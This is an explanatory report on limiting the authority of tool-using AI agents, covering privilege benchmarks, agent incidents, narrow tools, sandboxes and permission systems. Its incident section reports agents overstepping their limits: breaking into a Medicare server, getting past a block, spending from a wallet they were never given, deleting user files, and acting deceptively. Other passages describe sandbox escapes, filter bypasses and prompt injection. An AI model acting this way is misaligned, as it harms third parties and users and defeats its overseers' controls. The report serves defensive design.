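After 1,500 training tasks, the model safely completed 98.5% of runs on tasks it hadn't practised, up from 64.4%, and excess authority fell from 4.6% of runs to 0.8%. But it hardly improved on ToolPrivBench, going from 45.2% to 45.0%. Tu and Tu then added 400 tasks, half of them in the style of ToolPrivBench, which lowered the rate to 38.1%, or 26.7% with a least-privilege instruction.

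The model seems to have learned restraint mainly in situations like those in its training. The 98.5% also comes from the best of three training runs. In a smaller test, that run scored 97.6% and the other two about 86%. Tu and Tu recommend adding the training to permission checks and sandboxes rather than replacing them.

### Written limits and convenient tools

*FORTIS*, a benchmark from May 2026, suggests that even strong models often ignore the limits they are given in writing. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, study skills, which are reusable written guides that tell an agent how to do a type of task and what it may do along the way. The benchmark covers email, online shopping and file management, and tests ten models in two stages:

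1. The model reads a request and picks one of 20 skills. The correct choice is the least privileged skill that can handle the request. There are 600 requests.
2. The model receives a suitable skill, its full written guide and a list of 56 to 62 tools, and picks the tools to use. There are 1,543 requests.

The models' failure rates ranged from 35.5% of requests (Claude Opus 4.7) to 52.7% (GPT-5.4) in the first stage, and from 45.2% (Qwen 3.6-Max) to 66.6% (GPT-5.4) in the second. Most failures involved too much privilege, and the rest were empty or unusable answers. When a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer inputs, every model failed at least 75% of the time.

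The convenience result is the most relevant to a Python REPL. A growth-rate tool needs two revenues and a number of years, each in the right field, while a REPL accepts anything in one field. If models prefer tools that need less careful input, an agent with both may keep choosing the REPL.

The failure rates are probably inflated. In the second stage, a model fails if it picks any tool outside the reference answer, even a read-only one. The models also only named tools rather than using them. These differences from ToolPrivBench may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so well there but chose excessive privilege in 56.0% of second-stage requests here.

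The gap between models is also much smaller in this test. The highest second-stage failure rate is about 1.5 times the lowest, whereas the highest rate in ToolPrivBench is about 25 times the lowest. How much the choice of model matters therefore depends heavily on the situation. A larger model isn't reliably safer either, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in both stages.

Li and colleagues conclude that software outside the model has to enforce the limits. This is good advice even if their exact percentages are wrong, because a written limit depends on the model following it every time, and no model in any of these studies did.

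### Harm without an attacker

In ToolPrivBench and FORTIS, the user makes an ordinary request and no one tries to trick the model. Real agents have also done harm under those conditions. Forlini reports that by mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents in which its agents ignored instructions or did things their developers hadn't authorised.

The best-known incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails that the government released. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia.

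In an email to Services Australia, OpenAI said the model had found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It had read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information, and *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes the prime minister saying something similar.

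Neither Information Age's account of the breach nor the email, as quoted there, names the agent's tools. The agent must have been able to send requests to websites, but it could have done so with a Python REPL, a command line or a browser. The incident is therefore evidence about agents with internet access, not about Python tools in particular. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already recommended what to include in incident reports and what records developers should keep for investigators. A list of the agent's tools would be an obvious thing to include, because other developers need it to tell whether their agents could do the same.

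The breach had at least three causes. The model used unauthorised means for a harmless task, OpenAI had given it access to the live internet, and the portal had a security flaw. Removing any one of them would probably have prevented the breach. A sandbox that protected only OpenAI's own files would not have helped, because the damage was on someone else's server. A list of approved websites would not have helped either if it had included the portal as a reasonable source on medical spending.

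A model's skill can increase the harm that a tool makes possible. A weak model would have obtained only public statistics from the portal, but the OpenAI agent could find and use a flaw in it, which let the agent reach non-public files through the same internet connection. Developers may therefore have to reassess a tool's authority after upgrading the model.

Forlini describes two similar cases from June. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after getting around a block. In its written reasoning, it had questioned several times whether this was ethical. During a test, another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it. It reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned".

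Training may have encouraged such behaviour. The automated grader for the hospital task marked some of the agent's answers as correct and did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained them. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, on a separate incident that came to light in July. Bengio argues that when a scoring program overlooks cheating, the reward makes cheating more likely next time.

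OpenAI's response addressed both the access and the model. It blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring. This was sensible because blocking a connection works immediately, while better grading may take several rounds of training to have an effect.

Agents have also harmed their own users. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records complaints from several developers that GPT-5.6 had deleted important files and whole databases without permission. The entry's summary is AI-generated and based on those reports, so it is fairly weak evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a broader catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and acted deceptively.

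None of these sources shows how often such incidents happen. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of agent runs. At that scale, a failure rate of one in a hundred million would still produce ten incidents per billion runs, so a model that broke into a government server could still be extremely reliable on average.

### What narrower tools cannot prevent

Tool design can't remove the harm made possible by the access a task requires. The research assistant needs only public web pages and arithmetic, so well-designed tools would leave it able to do very little harm. If it deleted the company's files through an unconfined REPL, it would be fair to blame the tool more than the model's output.

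A coding agent is different because it has to change files to be useful. Its developer can restrict it to one project and keep backups, but a tool that can edit one file in that project can usually damage the others too. Once access is limited to what the task requires, safety depends on the model's judgement and on whoever checks its work. The Medicare case is similar because an agent that researches spending on the open web has to contact websites its developer has never examined.

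An agent can cause harm by giving a wrong answer, even if it has no dangerous access. Suppose it reports that Norrvik grew by 37.5% instead of 60%, and the company makes the bad decision to drop the supplier because of that figure. The calculator worked correctly and the agent stayed within its authority. OWASP treats this risk separately, as misinformation.

Better tools can prevent some wrong answers. A growth-rate tool with separate fields for the earlier and later revenue would have used the right formula. It would still give a wrong result if the model took a figure from the wrong year or misread the report. Having a person check the sources is more likely to catch these mistakes than limiting what the tool can access.

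Removing a REPL can make wrong answers more common, because language models are worse at long calculations without code. A calculator that accepts powers avoids this problem for the Norrvik question. For a financial model with thousands of steps, the company might reasonably keep Python and restrict what the code can access.

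## Replacing the shell with narrower tools

The research assistant used its Python REPL for one line of arithmetic, and a much less powerful tool would have returned the same number. The table lists four replacements, from narrowest to broadest.

| Replacement | What it parses | What it refuses | What the research assistant can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code tool | Nothing | Every calculation request | Search, read pages and do short sums in its own text, with occasional slips |
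| Function with typed inputs | Named fields, each with a fixed type and range | Missing, extra or impossible values | Work out growth rates, always with the right formula |
| Arithmetic evaluator | One expression made of numbers and operators | Variables, text, imports and any function not on a short list | Work out both growth rates and do other arithmetic |
| Interpreter for a subset of Python | A whole program | Anything the interpreter doesn't implement, such as opening a file | Compare many suppliers, use loops and run long calculations |

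A company could also keep full Python and put a filter in front of it that rejects dangerous code. This is much weaker than the similar-looking option in the last row of the table.

### An evaluator for arithmetic

For the yearly growth rate, the model would send an arithmetic evaluator the expression `((400 / 250) ** (1 / 4) - 1) * 100`. A safe evaluator handles it like this:

1. It parses the text into a syntax tree, in which each operator is a branching point and each number is a leaf.
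2. It compares every part of the tree with a list of permitted kinds, such as numbers, brackets and the operators for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power.
3. If it finds anything else, it rejects the whole expression and returns an error.
4. It calculates the result from the leaves upwards, using its own code for each operator, and returns about 12.47.

The last step provides most of the safety. Unlike some of the vulnerable calculators, the evaluator never passes the text to Python's `eval`, and it contains no code for opening a file or a connection. If the developer forgets to permit an operator, the model only gets an error message.

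An evaluator still needs limits on size and time, because a short expression with several stacked powers can produce a number too large for the machine's memory.

### Functions with typed inputs

A purpose-built function, such as the growth-rate tool suggested earlier (here named `growth_rate`), can calculate even less. The agent program checks the function's input fields before running anything, and would reject an earlier revenue of zero or text in place of a number.

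The drawback is that each new kind of question may need a new function. If an employee asks for Norrvik's average profit margin over five years, `growth_rate` can't calculate it, but an arithmetic evaluator could.

Functions are a better choice for anything that reaches outside the agent. NCC Group's *Autonomous AI Agents: A Hidden Risk in Insecure smolagents CodeAgent Usage* gives this advice for smolagents, a Hugging Face library for agents that act by writing Python. The generated code should handle only logic, maths, text and tool calls. If the agent needs a database or the internet, the developer should write a specific tool with its own constraints instead of letting the generated code import more libraries.

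A typed input can still give an agent too much authority. `fetch_page` takes a single web address, but that address could belong to an attacker or to an internal company system. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks, found that the frameworks let developers choose which tools an agent has but don't authorise each call by default. The developer therefore has to check the values as well as the types, for example by making `fetch_page` refuse internal addresses.

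### Interpreters that lack dangerous operations

Some work does need a program. To rank forty suppliers by growth, the agent would have to call `growth_rate` forty times or write one loop.

Monty, from the software company Pydantic, is an interpreter for such programs. According to Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, it parses Python code and runs it on its own virtual machine, written in Rust, instead of using CPython, the standard Python interpreter. Code in Monty cannot access files, environment variables or the network unless the developer attaches a folder or supplies a function that the code may call.

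The authority of such an interpreter is therefore easy to state. If the developer supplies functions f₁ to fₙ and no folders, then

A(interpreter) = A(f₁) ∪ A(f₂) ∪ … ∪ A(fₙ)

Without functions supplied by the developer, the program can only calculate and return a result. Adding `fetch_page` lets it contact anything that function can reach, thousands of times in a loop, so a limit on the number of calls would be sensible.

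Monty also starts quickly. Pydantic's *Monty* gives a total of 1.2 milliseconds to create a sandbox and run an agent's code, compared with about 900 milliseconds for a local Docker container. Pydantic took these measurements itself, but even a much smaller difference would matter to an agent that runs code at every step.

Pydantic says that Monty lets developers safely run model-written code inside their own process, but it also labels version 0.0.21 as experimental and "not ready for prime time". A company with customer records on the server should give more weight to the warning. In *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison (2026) describes Monty as a Python-like language covering a subset of Python, and runs it inside WebAssembly, a format with its own sandbox. With this second sandbox, an error in Monty would not immediately expose the machine.

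### Why filters in front of full Python fail

A filter checks a program for forbidden names or constructs before it runs and passes everything else to ordinary Python. The dangerous functions are still there, and the filter only tries to stop the program from reaching them.

A Python program can reach the same function in many ways. Functions are values, so one function can have several names or be stored inside another object. Libraries load other libraries, so a permitted data analysis library may hold a reference to a forbidden module. A program can also construct a name while it runs, after the filter has checked the code. An attacker needs only one way that the developer has not blocked.

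By Rice's theorem, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever call a given function, so any filter must reject some harmless programs or accept some harmful ones. An arithmetic evaluator rejects nearly everything, including harmless programs, which is fine because its users only need arithmetic. A filter for data analysis can't be so strict, because its users want most of Python to work.

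PandasAI is a library that turns questions about tables into Python code. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, reviewed an internal tool built on the library. PandasAI checked the generated code for dangerous operations, but the team got past the checks through libraries that the permitted libraries had imported. This gave the team remote code execution, and the vulnerability is now listed as CVE-2024-12366.

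The repairs took a long time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | An outside researcher publicly reports an initial problem |
| June 2024 | NVIDIA reports further problems to the maintainers |
| July 2024 | The maintainers release a fix for the demonstrated attack |
| 20 November 2024 | The maintainers confirm that fix through CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports |
| 25 November 2024 | NVIDIA shares a new demonstration that still gets past the filter |
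| February 2025 | CERT/CC issues the CVE |

Each fix addressed the latest attack without changing the design. The maintainers later added a component that uses a language model to check whether the code is safe, and an extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA says attackers can still get around the safety check. It concludes that filtering is useful as an extra layer but only isolation is a reliable boundary. NVIDIA also recommends its own products for isolation, but the timeline supports its conclusion regardless.

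Langroid, another agent framework, had a similar flaw in 2026. Its agent for questions about tables ran model-written expressions with `eval`, and Langroid's developers had tried to restrict what those expressions could reach. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2581* (2026) reports that the restriction was incomplete, so prompt injection could lead to remote code execution in applications that had full evaluation switched on. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.0, partly because the damage is rated as able to spread beyond Langroid. Version 0.65.2 fixes it.

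PandasAI and Langroid made different mistakes, one in a filter on the code and the other in a restriction on the environment it ran in. In both cases, code that got past the protection could use all of Python.

The local executor in smolagents is harder to classify. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* explains that the executor loads the syntax tree of the model's program and carries out the operations one at a time, much as an arithmetic evaluator does, instead of using the ordinary Python interpreter. But the executor is itself a Python program, and the values it handles are ordinary Python objects, linked as usual to other objects and modules. It must check each step for routes back to full Python, so it has some of the weaknesses of a filter.

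Researchers have found such routes at least twice. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* records an escape from version 1.14.0 through permitted modules and functions, despite checks before and during execution. JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) reports another in versions before 1.21.0, caused by incomplete checks on some of Python's special attributes. JFrog gives it a score of 7.6 and notes that an attacker would need prompt injection to exploit it.

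Hugging Face calls the executor a "first layer of security" and tells users that no solution will be completely safe. This record supports that description, but a developer who sees only the words "secure executor" might rely on the executor too much.

Monty avoids this problem because its programs never handle CPython's objects. Its own code and the functions a developer supplies could still have flaws. Monty is also much newer than smolagents' executor, so a short list of known escapes would be weak evidence that it is safe.

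### Limits that change with the task

A narrower tool reduces the agent's authority for every request, but an agent that does several kinds of work may need different authority for each, such as sending email for one request and only reading it for another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which developers can set these limits: the tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the values in each call, the data that comes back, and the authority an agent passes to another agent.

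The same survey argues that researchers should measure how many attacks a limit stops, how often it blocks legitimate work, and how much it bothers the user. If they counted only the attacks stopped, a system that refused everything would get a perfect score.

#### Hiding risky tools until the task needs them

In *risk-aware causal gating*, the agent program recalculates at every step which tools the model may see. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give each tool a contract that states:

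- the facts that must hold before the tool can run
- the facts that its use establishes
- its risk level (low, medium or high)
- any authorisation it needs, such as a confirmed recipient for an email

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. If the goal is already met, show no tools.
2. Search for the cheapest sequence of tools that leads from the current facts to the goal. The cost of a sequence is the number of steps plus λ times the total risk, where a low-risk tool counts as 0, a medium-risk tool as 1 and a high-risk tool as 4.
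3. Take the tools that could run next in that sequence, and hide any risky ones that lack authorisation.
4. If this leaves nothing, show the lowest-risk tool that could obtain a missing authorisation. If no trusted tool can obtain it, stop and ask for outside help.

The setting λ controls how strongly the program avoids risk. With the default of λ = 2, one call to a high-risk Python REPL would have a weight of 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. One call to a low-risk calculator has a weight of 1, so the program would choose up to eight calculator calls over one REPL call.

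Iyer and Babu tested this on 80 simulated tasks in which a dangerous tool looked useful before it was authorised. They ran each task with three versions of an injected instruction, and compared the method with an older one that ignores risk and shows only the tools needed for the next step. On all seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, the share of runs with a dangerous call fell from 25% to zero. The models still completed every task that required a risky action. The method used about 17% more tokens because of the extra authorisation steps.

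Zero dangerous calls is the expected result, since a model can't call a tool that the program has removed. The 25% also follows from the test design, because exactly 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut that the older method would expose. A more informative test let the injected text forge the authorisation, and dangerous calls returned to 25%. The protection therefore depends entirely on keeping untrusted text from establishing the facts that authorise a call.

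It also depends on sensible contracts. In the benchmark, reading an email counts as approval to delete it, so the authorisation check adds little protection for the delete tool. A badly chosen λ also blocks real work. At λ = 0.5, half the tasks that needed a risky action failed.

The research assistant would benefit mainly because `python_repl` would stay hidden whenever a calculator is enough. If a task did require the REPL, the program would have to show the model the whole tool, because the method doesn't control what the model puts into an authorised call.

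#### Granting the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to agents that work in users' accounts on services such as Gmail or Slack. Most such services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give another program limited access without revealing a password. OAuth divides this access into "scopes", each of which allows a fixed set of operations, such as reading calendar events.

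MiniScope first builds a hierarchy from the service's public documentation. If every operation in scope 1 is also in scope 2, scope 2 is broader and goes above scope 1. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every planned operation. In mathematical terms, it chooses xᵥ = 1 for each scope *v* that it requests and xᵥ = 0 for the rest, and minimises

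Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

on the condition that at least one chosen scope allows each planned operation. The cost of a scope reflects how many operations it allows.

If the plan needs new permissions, MiniScope prompts the user, who can refuse them or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. It then checks every call against the granted permissions and adds the user's real credentials only to permitted calls, so the model never has the credentials.

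The search is necessary because services often have several scopes that allow the same operation, as Google Calendar does for 24 of 37 operations. But which set of scopes is "smallest" depends on how one counts. Suppose a plan needs operations a and d. One scope allows a, b and c, another allows b, c and d, and a third allows all four plus e. If MiniScope adds up the number of operations in each scope, the two narrow scopes total 3 + 3 = 6 and the broad one totals 5. It would then pick the broad scope and grant e, which the plan doesn't need and which might allow the agent to delete everything. Counting each operation only once would avoid this.

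*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's description doesn't discuss whether there is only one best answer. Two minimal sets might each allow something that the other forbids, and using a cost formula to choose between them would automate a security decision that a person should make.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests generated for ten real applications and found that it added 1% to 6% to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the permissions instead, commercial models found the best set in 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. At the upper end, users might well start approving requests without reading them.

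A scope also doesn't restrict the details of a call. Permission to send email lets an agent write to an attacker as well as to a colleague. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that finer scopes can't fix this, because the right recipient or amount often depends on the task. Zhu and colleagues accept that MiniScope can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions it has already granted.

The research assistant has no user accounts to protect, so MiniScope would do little for it now. It would become relevant if the company connected the assistant to employees' calendars or mail. MiniScope would not limit a REPL running under the server account, because Python can use that account's files without permission from an online service.

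#### Rules on the values in each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts both which tools an agent can call and what inputs it can pass to them. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under certain conditions, such as "allow `send_email` if the recipient is Alice". Before each call, Progent checks the forbid rules, then the allow rules, and blocks the call if no rule matches.

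Writing a policy by hand for every question would be impractical, so a language model drafts one from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can be true together, then compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent accepts the new policy P′ automatically only when

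A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that it allows nothing new. Any other change needs approval. For the Norrvik question, this might happen:

| Event | Proposed change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asks the question | Allow `search` and `growth_rate` | Becomes the starting policy |
| The search finds Norrvik's website | Also allow `fetch_page` on that site | Needs approval, because it allows new calls |
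| The agent identifies the two reports it needs | Limit `fetch_page` to those two addresses | Takes effect automatically |
| A hostile page asks for the server's keys to go to another site | Allow that site | Needs approval, and the call fails without it |

On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent remained about as useful. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the attacks that still succeeded involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

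In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed change to imitate a careless user. The results therefore show that the language model wrote good policies, and don't depend on the logical guarantee. The first policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the starting policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes were expansions, which suggests that such reviews would be manageable, although benchmark tasks may be more predictable than real ones.

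*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool's result might lead the system to relax them. The approval step works well against the second problem, but only if somebody is willing to refuse. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that need no extra authority. For example, if Norrvik's own website were hostile and the policy allowed the whole site, a request to that site could still leak information.

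These rules work well for `growth_rate` or `send_email`, where each input has a clear meaning. But the only input to `python_repl` is a program, so a rule about its contents would be another filter in front of a full Python interpreter. Progent could block the REPL altogether, but it couldn't make open-ended calls to it safe.

### What narrower tools cost in performance

Developers have a good reason to resist narrow tools, because models often work better when they can write code. Most of the recent evidence compares two ways of calling the same fixed tools. Usually, the model requests each tool separately and receives every result. Alternatively, the model writes a short program that calls the tools as functions, and receives only what the program prints.

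Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared writing code with making separate tool calls on 309 tasks, using 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. Code matched or beat separate calls for 11 of the models. The largest gain was 10.6 percentage points, for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Three other OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored about 20 to 27 points lower with code because they wrote line breaks incorrectly and their programs failed to run.

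Code helped most with long tasks. It had an 18.8-point advantage in tasks with at least 12 dependent calls, but no such advantage in short chains. Claude Sonnet 5 began to omit calls when it had to make about 70 separate ones at once, but it completed all 100 with code. The functions in this study only recorded their inputs, so the study measured whether models requested the right calls, not whether they finished real work.

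Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, checked the final result of each task in a simulated company with 42 tools, using three open models:

| Model | Success with separate calls | Success with code | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 70% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 90% |

Gemma's gain in success was too small to distinguish from chance. The token savings were large for all three models, because they didn't have to receive every tool's description on every turn or copy each result into the next call.

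When Rai removed the descriptions of what each function returns, success with code fell to 66.4% for Gemma and 16.0% for Nemotron, well below their results with separate calls. A developer who moves to code without describing what each function returns could therefore lower a weaker model's success rate.

Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, also found that code used fewer tokens, less time and fewer turns than separate tool calls, with similar quality on most tasks. Separate calls were sometimes better for work such as summarising text, where the model benefits from considering each result before the next step. Code execution also had a larger attack surface, and several of their attacks succeeded without escaping the sandbox, by influencing the program the model wrote with its permitted tools. They recommend strict lists of permitted operations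 in addition to isolation.

None of this shows that an agent needs an unrestricted shell. The programs in these studies mainly need variables, loops and calls to supplied functions, all of which a restricted interpreter could in principle provide. But Rai and Patel and colleagues ran the code in ordinary processes, so it is still uncertain how often models' code would fail because it used features that a subset of Python lacks.

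Coding agents are a separate case. When Yang and colleagues limited Claude Code and Codex to one code-execution tool, the agents succeeded about as often, but their costs changed. On computation tasks with Claude Code, the single tool was 24.6% cheaper than the cheapest alternative. On software repairs, it was 19.9% cheaper with Codex but appeared to be 14.4% more expensive with Claude Code, though the latter difference could be due to chance. Every version in the study could run shell commands or code, so the results show that a coding agent can do without many specialised tools, but not that it can do without a general one.

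An arithmetic evaluator is enough for the Norrvik question, but for an assistant that compares hundreds of suppliers, a restricted interpreter with a few documented functions is probably the best replacement. If employees need pandas or other full Python libraries, none of the narrower tools will be enough, and the company will have to isolate the code it runs.

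## Isolating the code that runs

Once the research assistant has full Python, the company can't stop the model from occasionally writing harmful code. But the company can run that code somewhere with very little to read, damage or contact. A program that deletes every file would then delete only a few temporary ones.

A sandbox's protection depends partly on how hard it is for code to escape and partly on what the company puts inside it. A virtual machine is little help if it contains the customer database and has an open internet connection.

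### Types of sandbox

The operating system's kernel controls files, memory and network connections, and programs request access to them through system calls. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles the system calls from the code inside.

| Type | What the code has to itself | What it shares | What a kernel flaw could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS or Bubblewrap on Linux | A restricted view of files and network | The host's kernel, and often its installed programs | Control of the whole machine |
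| Container, such as Docker | Its own files, process list and network settings | The host's kernel | Control of the whole machine |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | The same as a container, plus a substitute kernel | The host's kernel, but only for a small set of requests | Control of the machine, though fewer flaws are within reach |
| Small virtual machine, such as Kata Containers | A complete kernel and simulated hardware | The physical hardware and the virtualisation software | Control of the virtual machine only, unless the virtualisation software also has a flaw |
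| WebAssembly in the browser, such as Pyodide | A Python interpreter inside the browser's own sandbox | The employee's browser and computer | Control of the employee's computer, but only after an escape from the browser |

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* groups process sandboxes with Docker containers because both expose the host's kernel to the code inside them. This is riskier for a REPL than for ordinary software, where the developer chose the code, because an attacker who controls the model can run code that targets a kernel flaw. NVIDIA therefore recommends full virtualisation, and considers gVisor better than a shared kernel but potentially weaker than a virtual machine.

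gVisor, which Google developed, is a program that acts as a second kernel between the code and the host. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel, so an attacker has fewer kernel functions to aim at. But gVisor doesn't support every system call, and programs that open many files run more slowly.

The damage from an escape also depends on what else is on the machine. If the company runs its containers on a separate server with no customer records, escaped code can reach only that server, its other containers and whatever its network connection allows. This could well be safer than running the code in a virtual machine on the server that holds the records.

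**Start-up time.** A process sandbox starts in milliseconds. A container usually takes up to about a second (Pydantic measured 900 milliseconds for Docker), and gVisor takes about as long. A small virtual machine takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds because it has to start its own kernel. Pyodide often needs several seconds on first use because the browser has to download the interpreter and its libraries.

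These differences matter less for an agent than for a website. NVIDIA notes that virtualisation often adds only modest overhead compared with calling a language model. If each of the six rounds in the Norrvik example took three seconds, a virtual machine that started in one second would add about 6% to the total time. The delay would matter more if the agent made a hundred tool calls and started a new machine for each one.

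**Library support.** Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines run ordinary Python, so pandas works normally, and gVisor rarely causes problems for data analysis. Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. It includes pandas and NumPy, but other libraries with compiled parts need a version built for Pyodide. Code in Pyodide also can't start other programs.

Pyodide protects the company's server very well, since the code runs in the employee's browser instead. Only two apps in the LLMSmith study did this. The company still has to protect the employee, because code in Pyodide can normally call the JavaScript of the page that loaded it. If the employee is logged in to that page's application, the code might act in the employee's name. Running Pyodide in an isolated frame with its own web origin avoids this.

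For a research assistant on a server with customer records, a small virtual machine is the best general choice. A container on a machine with nothing else of value is a reasonable second choice.

### Controls around the sandbox

The table lists the six main controls and the harm each would prevent if a hostile page got the research assistant to run malicious code.

| Control | Harm it stops |
|---|---|
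| No network by default | The code sends company files straight to a stranger, or contacts an internal system that trusts the server |
| A short list of allowed addresses | The same harm through any site that isn't on the list, when the code needs some outside access |
| No stored secrets | The code reads the company's key for the language model, and the attacker runs up a bill |
| Short-lived credentials | The attacker uses a stolen credential days or weeks later |
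| No writable configuration files | The code changes a start-up script and so runs again later, outside the sandbox |
| A fresh environment for each user | The code leaves something behind that reads the next employee's data |

The operating system or the network should enforce these controls, not the agent program. The agent program can inspect a tool call before running it, but it has no control over any other program the code then starts. NVIDIA reports that attackers commonly exploit this by reaching a restricted tool through an approved one. Operating-system rules cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

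The sandbox should also cover more than the REPL. According to NVIDIA, many agent systems isolate only their command-line tools and leave file editing, search and start-up scripts outside the sandbox. In the research assistant, `fetch_page` could still open internal web pages even if `python_repl` ran in its own virtual machine.

#### Network access

The Norrvik calculation needs no network access, because `search` and `fetch_page` find the revenues and the model copies them into the code. If a later task needed daily exchange rates, the company could allow connections to one central bank's address. Limits on outgoing connections (egress control) also protect other people's servers, which file restrictions can't do.

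An address list also has to cover indirect routes. A permitted site may redirect a request to another site, so the destination should also have to be on the list. Programs also look up a site's numeric address through the Domain Name System (DNS), and the lookup can carry data. NVIDIA recommends permitting lookups only through trusted DNS servers.

A closed network makes it harder to install libraries. The company can build the sandbox with pandas already installed, or allow installs from one checked package source. Open access to every package on the internet would undo much of the protection, because installing a package can run code written by its author.

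#### Secrets

The usual advice is to give keys to a program as environment variables so that they never reach the disk. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* points out that this is reasonable only if the container runs nothing but the developer's own code, because code from a model can read the variables too.

A safer method keeps the key outside the sandbox and adds it to requests on their way out. Google's *Environments in managed agents* describes one such system:

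1. The developer stores the key with Google and names the sites that may receive it.
2. The sandbox gets an environment variable that contains only a placeholder.
3. The model's code uses the placeholder in a request to an outside site.
4. A proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic passes through, checks the destination. If the site is on the key's list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key.

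Code that prints its environment variables gets only the placeholder, but hostile code can misuse the key without having a copy of it. While the sandbox is running, the code can send any request to a permitted site and the proxy will authorise it, including deletions if the key allows them. The key therefore needs narrow permissions as well as safe storage.

Short lifetimes limit how long a leaked credential can be used. If theft is equally likely at any point in a credential's lifetime, the thief has half of it left on average, which is about six months for a one-year key and seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute token. An automated attack can still do a lot in seven minutes, so a short lifetime mainly prevents later misuse.

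#### Configuration files and leftovers

Even a sandbox with no software flaws can fail if the code inside it can edit a file that another program later runs. Such files include shell start-up files and the settings that launch an agent's tools. NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory: limits on outgoing connections, no writing outside the agent's working folder, and no writing to configuration files anywhere. It would not let the agent change its own configuration even with the user's approval, so a person would have to make every such change by hand.

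The research assistant could save charts in one folder and have read-only access to everything else in the sandbox. Its own source code should be outside the sandbox.

Leftover files and variables are a problem for any agent with several users. NVIDIA describes two solutions: creating a sandbox for each task and destroying it afterwards, or rebuilding a longer-lived one on a schedule, such as weekly. A weekly rebuild could suit one programmer working on one project, but it is too infrequent for a shared assistant. An assistant that receives 200 questions a day would handle about 1,000 questions from different employees in the same environment each working week.

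### What NVIDIA's testers found

NVIDIA's AI Red Team spent six months assessing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. Most of them took requests through a chat. NVIDIA reports that the agents it managed to exploit usually had the same weaknesses, whatever framework they used:

- **No access control.** Several agents held one person's credentials but answered anybody on the internal network.
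- **Arbitrary code execution.** The agents had tools that could run any command or program.
- **No egress control.** The agents could connect to outside addresses freely.
- **Exposed secrets.** Keys and tokens were in plain text where the agent could read them.

The research assistant with an unconfined REPL has at least the last three of these four problems. None of the four is a flaw in the sandbox software, which suggests that a company should check its connections and keys before comparing types of virtual machine.

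NVIDIA calls missing access control the most common of the four weaknesses but doesn't say how many agents it assessed, how many had each weakness or how many withstood the tests. The findings are useful as a checklist, but they don't show how common these weaknesses are or how much each control helps.

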